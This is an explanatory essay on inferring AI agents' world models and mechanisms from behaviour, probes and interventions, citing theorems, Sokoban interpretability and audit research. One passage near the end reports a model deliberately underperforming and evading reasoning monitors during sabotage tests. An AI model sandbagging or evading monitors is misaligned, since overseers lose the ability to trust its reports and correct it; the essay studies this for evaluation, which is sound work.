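Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. The AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. Now it must treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

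In the example, patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI could have either of two internal models of the patients. The table shows which treatments work for each type.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Without the second drug (both models) | With it, first model | With it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
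| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| **Success of A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Success of B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the second drug, the models make the same predictions for every patient, so an AI with either model gives everyone treatment B. Their predictions differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. With the drug, an AI with the first model expects success rates of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so it will keep giving B. An AI with the second model expects 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so it will switch to A. An observer who only sees patients who don't take the drug can't tell whether the AI will switch, however many patients they see.

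### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an AI grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the correct probability of every outcome of every decision there. They also assume that the AI always chooses the decision with the best expected result according to its model. The observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision, which is far more information than a success rate provides.

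Under these assumptions, the AI is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

In the medical example, the drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1, and those of them who recover on treatment B make up 40% of all patients. The other 60% of patients have a natural level of 0, and the data don't show how they would respond at level 1. Anywhere from none to all of them could recover on B, so the observer can conclude only that the AI expects B to succeed for between 40% and 100% of patients. The same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 80% for A.

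The observer can rule out A only if B's lowest possible value is above A's highest. Here B's lowest is 0.4 and A's highest is 0.8, so A remains possible. B also remains possible, because A's lowest possible value, 0.2, is below B's highest, 1.0.

Bellot and colleagues prove this rule in general. When the AI knows nothing else about the patient, their Theorem 1 allows an observer to rule out decision A in favour of decision B exactly when

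P_B(z, success) − [P_A(z, success) + 1 − P_A(z)] > 0

Here z is the value the intervention imposes, and the probabilities are those the observer recorded before the intervention. If the result isn't positive, there are always two internal models that fit all the data but lead to different decisions, so better analysis of the same data couldn't distinguish them.

The rule is more useful when the new condition was already common. Suppose that 90% of patients naturally had blood pressure at level 1, and that their recovery rate was 80% on B and 20% on A. Among patients who take the drug, B would then succeed for 72% to 82% and A for 18% to 28%. The lowest value for B is 44 percentage points above the highest for A, so the observer can be sure that the AI will choose B.

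The possible range also narrows if the observer knows that the AI is grounded in several environments, each with a different experimental change. By contrast, if everyone knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data.

Real systems won't meet the assumptions exactly, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. If the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, the two differences fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88 in the researchers' simulations. The AI may also have learned its own notion of health. If it counts at least 90% of recorded recoveries as successes, the differences are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how its notion relates to recorded recoveries, both fall to −1, and the data don't help predict its choice.

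Behaviour does not determine some of an agent's beliefs, even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have done better or worse as a member of another group, such as the other sex. They prove that any observed behaviour is consistent with an AI that believes the change of group would make no difference, and also with one that believes it would make a large difference.

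### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

The observer in the medical example watches an AI pursue one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let the observer set the goals instead. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, the observer can use the agent's choices alone to work out how its environment behaves.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A simple goal is to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is called the goal's depth, or into alternatives, as in "fix the machine or find an engineer". The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the current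 goal and what has happened so far.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This failure rate differs from the share of runs that fail. If even the best possible agent achieves a goal only 5% of the time, an agent that also succeeds 5% of the time has a failure rate of 0.

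Now take a robot in front of a door with a sticky handle, which opens on 30% of tries. The observer wants to find out this probability by asking the robot to do one of two things:

- press a red button, then try the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then try the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The buttons do nothing except show which option the robot has chosen. The table gives the chance that each option succeeds.

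| k | At most k openings (red) | More than k openings (blue) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. The observer needs to see only the first button press for each k, not the robot trying the door.

A less competent robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 2 and k = 3, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

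For a true probability p, an estimate p̂ and goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt at the door uses two sub-goals, one for trying the handle and one for the result. Pressing the button uses one more, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1.

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound for depth 10 is √(0.5 / (9 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.25. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which is nearly useless. For depth 100 the bound is √(0.5 / (99 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.075. A much weaker agent, with δ = 0.9, would need a depth of about 890 to reach that same 0.075 bound.

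The bound is less informative for rare events. If p = 0.01, the bound for depth 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than p itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state to recover the whole set of transition probabilities, which is the theorem's definition of a world model. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or was trained. It also doesn't use every goal up to depth n, since a small set of goals like the ones above is enough to recover each probability.

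### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

An agent that is good only at goals for the very next step doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. Suppose the room has two handles that open the door equally often, and someone asks the robot to have the door open at the next step. Turning the left handle is optimal whether the handles work 1% or 99% of the time, so an observer can't infer the probability from that choice.

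Offering the robot alternatives doesn't help either. A goal such as "have the door open or the window open at the next step" only enlarges the set of acceptable next states, and the robot still only needs to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't bound any transition probability from the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind. With deeper goals, the observer can make the robot choose between different numbers of successes over several attempts, and the best choice then depends on the transition probability itself.

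### Recovering the model in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
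| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the estimates. The procedure still worked fairly well, as long as the agents were good at deep goals on average. Asking about depths beyond 50 hardly improved the estimates, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves.

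The experiment is encouraging for the procedure, but it can't show that agents learn world models without being programmed to, because Richens and colleagues programmed these agents to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model.

### Adapting to changes takes more knowledge

Even a complete set of transition probabilities wouldn't be enough to resolve the medical example, because an agent can know how its environment responds to each of its own actions without knowing what would happen if someone else interfered with that environment.

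A boiler's pressure and gauge reading change together. An agent that knows the probabilities of each action's effects on the two can plan for any goal that involves them. But those probabilities usually fit both a world in which the pressure moves the gauge and one in which the gauge moves the pressure. If someone jams the gauge, only an agent that knows which one moves the other can tell that the pressure will keep rising.

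Richens and colleagues say an earlier theorem covers this kind of knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, including which variables influence which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one.

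Adaptation tests such as AGNI, which breaks a working plan but leaves the task possible, are therefore more informative than further tasks in an unchanged environment. But the theorem requires a set of changes large enough to distinguish every possible causal model, and AGNI's 345 changed tasks were not designed to do that. The agents it tested also fell well short of perfect adaptation.

### Random choices and hidden states

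The theorem on goals assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation and can see the full state of its environment. Neither is true of most language-model agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can see only in part.

Randomness makes the estimate less precise. If the agent is competent at goals of depth 2N + 1, the error is at most

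√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this is about 0.12, compared with about 0.075 for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The observer also has to ask the same question several times to find out which action the agent prefers.

The failure rate now has to be below 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons has at least half the best possible chance of success on every question, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 even if it knows nothing about the door.

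The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The observer has to state the goals in terms of the true states, even if the agent can't see them. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can press the right button and then move at random until it has made enough attempts. It may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the theorem no longer holds if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, an agent could be perfect at all such goals without knowing anything about the world. A time penalty might also invalidate the result, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

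Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it stay shut s times in a row. If p = 0.3, the chance of one opening is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, and the chance of four is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. A perfect robot therefore chooses three failures over one opening, but not four. From these two choices alone, the observer can conclude that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

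### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that for any suboptimal agent and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which the agent does worse, because small mistakes add up. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 independent steps does only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% as well as possible at all of them together.

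This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum goal depth. But it undermines their suggestion that an observer can get an arbitrarily accurate model from any agent with a failure rate below 1 by using deep enough goals. That suggestion is undermined because an imperfect agent's failure rate won't stay below a fixed limit as the goals get deeper. The proof by Lu and colleagues covers agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state, so an agent that also uses its memory could be an exception.

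Lu and colleagues therefore certify what an agent knows about one transition at a time. Their procedure offers a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. The second is more likely when

p > (r + 1) / (N + 1)

Suppose a robot will try a door nine times and must choose between two goals, exactly two openings or exactly three. A perfect robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows whether the door opens more than 30% of the time. If an observer offers the same choice for every pair of consecutive numbers from zero to nine, the robot's answers narrow the door's probability of opening to a range of one tenth.

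For a failure rate δ below 0.5, Lu and colleagues prove that the error for a certified transition is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the new bound is about 0.037. Lu and colleagues describe it as much tighter than the earlier bound, but their comparison puts the same number into both formulas. In their formula this is the number of attempts, but in the earlier one it is the number of sub-goals, and each attempt needs two sub-goals. For 100 attempts, the earlier bound is about 0.053, so the improvement is smaller than in their comparison. The second term of the new bound also doesn't shrink with more attempts, so for these values of p and δ the earlier bound is tighter beyond about 250 attempts.

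A more serious limitation is that the procedure needs the true probability as an input. It finds which values of p would fit the agent's choices if the agent had the stated failure rate, and certifies the transition only if the true value is among them. An evaluator can therefore use it to check whether an agent knows something the evaluator already knows. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the true values from a simulator or recorded data, and hope to remove the requirement later.

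In one experiment, in an environment with 20 states, the estimates for certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest. This result is less impressive because the procedure had selected those transitions for the match between the agent's choices and the true probabilities, which almost guaranteed smaller errors.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it tested what the agent could do. In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper.

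An observer who doesn't know how the environment really works can mistake an incompetent agent for a competent one with unusual beliefs about the world. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. A robot that keeps pulling at a locked door would be behaving sensibly in a world where that door often opened.

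### How far the assumptions are from a real agent

The theorems make it possible to identify an agent's world model by assuming that the agent is competent at many goals, much as Moore's limit on the number of states makes it possible to identify a sealed machine. They also require a much tidier environment than the one in which a code-repair agent works.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always return to the door and try again. An agent that has deleted a database without a backup can't return to the earlier state. They also assume that the probabilities never change, but websites and software packages change often. A program's files have a finite number of possible states, but far too many to go through one by one. Even the maze with 625 positions and five actions has about two million combinations of position, action and next position,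 although walls and distance rule out most of them.

Asking the questions may be just as hard. To learn how often a test suite fails at random, an evaluator would ask the agent either to create one file and then get at most 15 failures in 50 runs, or to create a different file and then get more than 15. A language-model agent might misunderstand this request or pick the first option because it came first, and its choice would then be weak evidence of how often the suite fails. The theorem excludes such agents by assuming competence at these strange goals, but an evaluator would have to check that the agent has it.

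Richens and colleagues also offer a version of the theorem that doesn't require the agent to be right about the world. If the agent has an internal model and does nearly as well as possible according to that model, the same procedure recovers the model, including any errors. An evaluator could then compare the recovered model with the real environment to find where the agent is wrong. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

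### Does the agent use the model?

The most important objection is that an observer may infer something from an agent's choices that nothing inside the agent represents. Suppose the robot's entire program is a list whose entries are "press blue" when k is 0, 1 or 2 and "press red" when k is 3 or more. From this list, an observer can work out that the door opens about 30% of the time. But the robot only looks up a colour, without ever calculating a probability or predicting what the door will do.

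Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". In their view, learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model.

Richens and colleagues make a stronger claim than some older theorems do. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues explain that its theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so even a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model. Other theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive beliefs and preferences that would explain an agent's choices, but these beliefs needn't be true. According to Richens and colleagues, it may be possible to derive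 such beliefs even for an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities, which an agent could hardly match across so many goals unless it, or whoever wrote its list, had learned something about the world.

The number of possible goals provides some evidence about the agent's mechanism, as the number of possible conversations did for Block's machine that looks up every reply. The number of goals grows so fast with depth that no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that is good at all of them must use a more compact method, and a world model with a planner is an obvious candidate. But the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition probability. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 questions for each, an agent could pass the whole test using a stored list of 100,000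 answers.

The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned an accurate model but plan badly with it, so its choices may not reveal the model.

### What remains when only the average is left

A single success rate meets none of the conditions in these theorems. An agent with an 80% success rate might have a failure rate of 0 if no agent could do better on any of the tasks. Or, like agent A in the earlier example, it might always fail the same fifth of its tasks, although a better agent could complete them. Its failure rate on those tasks is then 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The average doesn't show how well the agent did on each goal or what the best possible agent would have achieved. It also leaves out the agent's choices between alternatives, which are the only data Richens and colleagues' procedure uses.

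Recording only a robot's success rate can discard evidence of what it has learned. Suppose the robot attempts the two-button goal many times for each k from 0 to 9, always making the best choice and carrying it out perfectly. Its overall success rate is about 89%. A second robot that does the same in a building where the door opens on 70% of tries instead of 30% has the same success rate, because ten tries are as likely to produce three openings at the first door as three failures at the second. But the first robot switches from blue to red at k = 3 and the second at k = 7, so an observer who recorded the buttons could easily tell which door each robot had learned about.

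## Does looking inside the agent settle how it works?

A robot that presses the right button for a door could be predicting what the door will do, or it could be looking up a colour in a list. An evaluator with access to the robot's internal states can try to find out which. The evaluator guesses what the robot would have to represent to predict what the door will do, looks for internal activity that carries this information, alters that activity, and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes as expected if the guess is right.

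### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a neural network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or programmed it to plan. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not trained on.

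That score doesn't show whether the network plans ahead or has learned a large set of rules of thumb. The network solved more of the difficult levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few moves first. The improvement looks like a result of planning, but it could have another cause.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that the network might lay out its plan square by square. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. They looked in these numbers for the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never", if the player would not make that move.

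To find this information, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = w_k · g

where g is the 32 numbers for a square and w_k is a set of learned weights. The answer with the highest score wins. Such a simple probe can't work out a route by itself, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the network. For box directions, probes on the second layer had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 (F1 combines how many of a probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds). Probes that saw only the contents of the square scored between 0 and 0.31. Even with the eight neighbouring squares included, they reached only about 0.4.

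The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network started on a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues also tested a rival guess, that the network stores its plan as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes given all of a layer's activity predicted the next ten moves only a little better than probes given just the board. The network therefore probably doesn't store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

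A plan that researchers can read isn't necessarily one that the network uses, because it might be a by-product of whatever really chooses the moves. The researchers therefore rewrote the plan by adding a probe's weights to the network's activity:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The network normally takes the short path. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. For comparison, they repeated this with weights from untrained, random probes. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long path.

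| Layer altered | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes produced the detour too, so a few detours would have proved little. But the trained probes produced it so much more often that the network almost certainly acts on these directions. A success rate could not have revealed this, because every run counted in the table ended with a solved level and would have received the same pass as a run in which nobody had changed the plan.

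The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since much of it consists of examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) adds to this evidence by partly reverse-engineering a Sokoban network. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. When a planned route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can emerge. The theorems on recovering a world model from an agent's choices can't show that an agent uses its model in this way.

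However, Sokoban is a favourable case because the network's internal layout matches the board and the researchers guessed correctly what to look for. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan like this.

### Neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand

Finding structure inside a system is much easier than knowing what it means. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three games, including Donkey Kong.

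First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These 186 do small, general jobs, such as part of an addition, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing. Both findings were correct, but neither explained how the chip processes information.

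The same problems can arise with a neural network. A probe may find a pattern that merely accompanies the cause, and damaging a component may show only that the network needs it for something. The Sokoban experiment avoids much of these problems because the hypothesis predicted a particular detour, which random damage would rarely produce. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that their lesion experiments would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

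### Too many explanations for a tiny network

Even after a successful intervention, several explanations may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

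The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. They found 85 that gave perfect answers. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 each. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps, including when they altered those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

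The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if all the explanations predict behaviour and let people control it. Someone who only wants to steer the Sokoban player doesn't need a unique account of it. But explanations that make the same predictions for familiar inputs may make different ones for new inputs, and then it matters which is right.

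Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone would give the right answers. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore leaves A alone and B alone tied, and rules out the correct account, which includes both. Forcing one unit at a time to 0 distinguishes the three accounts.

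| Account | Ordinary inputs | Input 1, A forced to 0 | Input 1, B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | Correct | 1 | 1 |

Results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits made of different parts carried out identical functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so some of the disagreement may be harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different, equally defensible analyses were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Some of the variation may also be noise, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025)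 found that circuits from the same model can overlap very little when researchers resample the data.

### Inside language-model agents

Agents built on language models are harder to study than the Sokoban player because their inputs change at every step and researchers have no board to guide where they look. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step the agent had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that wasn't on the page.

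A linear probe could partly predict these invented actions before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it scored the invented one higher 80% of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held, the number of invalid actions in a typical 1,000 would fall from 326 to about 96.

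That would be a useful repair, but it explains little. The steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. When the researchers instead adjusted the components that seemed responsible, they fixed at most 8.9% of the invented actions. The computation appears to be spread over many parts of the model. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) similarly notes that when a probe monitoring an agent's use of tools warns that a choice is wrong, the warning doesn't show which of the alternatives is right.

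*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined internal and behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. Probes of the model's internal activity recovered a rough map of the agent's position and its goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in writing, its internal activity carried less information about the surroundings and more about the next move.

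When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door to unlock, the agent still reached its goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. About three-quarters (75%) of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This attraction to the key wasn't visible in the success rate, but the researchers could find it by watching the agent's behaviour, without access to its internals.

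### Can written reasoning replace internal evidence?

Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than probing its internal activity. The text often affects what the model does, as suggested by GPT-5.6 Sol's higher ARC-AGI-3 score when its reasoning was preserved. But models can leave out what influenced them, and the Sokoban player plans without writing any text.

How much the text reveals can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In some tests it deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them when asked to carry out sabotage.

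These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement in Astra's system card that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

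If an agent writes that it is copying an answer, evaluators have good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it isn't copying. Evaluators can test whether the written reasoning affects the agent's behavior by editing a step and checking whether the next action changes. This test won't help if models stop reasoning in words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts fear that outcome because Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing text. They mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further.

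### Do auditors need internal access?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs. The attack on KataGo supports their argument, because the attacker found the weakness with access to the program's network, although people could then exploit it through play alone.

Black-box tests also give more direct evidence than probes do of how a system would behave in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results reflect that behavior.

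In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases planted in models. Its success with black-box tools was strongly correlated with how readily a model stated its bias (ρ = 0.79). This suggests that black-box audits are more likely to fail when a model doesn't state what is driving its behaviour, so auditors most need other evidence in those cases.

Casper and colleagues' claim is convincing for audits meant to rule out hidden weaknesses or establish how a system reaches its decisions. An auditor who only wants to know how often an agent completes a particular kind of request can measure that from outside. Even with internal access, an auditor may not be able to answer the harder questions, as the 45,543 interpretations of a tiny network show.

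### From an internal clue to a new test

Evidence from inside an agent is often most useful for deciding what to test next. For example, an evaluator who knows that the Manhattan taxi model loses its place on long trips can test more long trips rather than more streets.

Aghzal and colleagues scrambled their web agent's internal record of the action list. The agent could still name the right page element if it had used that element earlier, because it recovered the name from its own history. This shows that the agent can copy an old name, but not that it does so when the list is readable. On an ordinary website, nobody can tell which source the agent used, because the name is the same in both.

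An evaluator could let the agent use a button called "Shop", then rename the button "Browse" and update the list of buttons. An agent that reads the list will choose "Browse", while one that copies from its history will try to use "Shop", which no longer exists.

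## When is a success rate enough to act on?

A company that pays for code repairs wants programs that work. If an agent fixes 95 of its next 100 faults, the company gains about as much whether the agent traced each fault through the program or recognised it from training. People often buy things because they work, without knowing how. Doctors, for example, gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

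Success rates also have practical advantages over evidence about mechanisms. An evaluator can calculate one without access to a model's internals, use it to compare agents with quite different designs, and base the result on a hidden test rather than someone's impression. Explanations are easier to dispute. The tiny network had 45,543 consistent interpretations, but anyone could check its answers. When Singh and colleagues rewarded a model for actions that looked like diagnosis, it produced more of them and completed fewer of the changed tasks.

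These advantages would be worth little if a score applied only to the test that produced it, but scores often predict other scores.

### Scores that predict other scores

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on pictures like those in their training data and then on pictures from a different source. For example, they trained models on satellite photographs taken up to 2013 and tested them on photographs from 2016 to 2018. The models' accuracies on the two sets usually fell close to a line:

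Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which spreads out the scores near 0% and 100%. With made-up values of a = −0.4 and b = 1, a model that scores 95% on familiar pictures scores 89% on new ones, and a model that scores 80% drops to 67%, so their ranking stays the same.

The line explained 99.7% of the variation in the transformed accuracies across 1,060 models for a remake of one popular test, and 98.4% across 162 models for the satellite photographs. On the popular test, old methods that compare a picture with stored examples fell on the same line as deep neural networks, so someone could predict a model's new accuracy without knowing which kind of system it was.

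Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital, which had stained and scanned the tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training examples had wrong labels, models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. This happened with satellite photographs only if training continued until the models had fitted the wrong labels too.

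These results are for classifiers, but agents' scores also seem to carry over to changed tasks to some extent. In AGNI, the rank correlations between original and changed tasks were about 0.79 or higher.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Such a number helps predict roughly how a model will rank on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. But Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) warn in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that factors extracted from benchmark results are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are included.

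### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou and colleagues propose a method called ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 sources of difficulty, such as the logical reasoning it requires, the knowledge of social science it requires and the amount of work it involves. A language model assigns each rating, from 0 to 5 or above, by following written rules. A puzzle about someone who doesn't know that her marble has been moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

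A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

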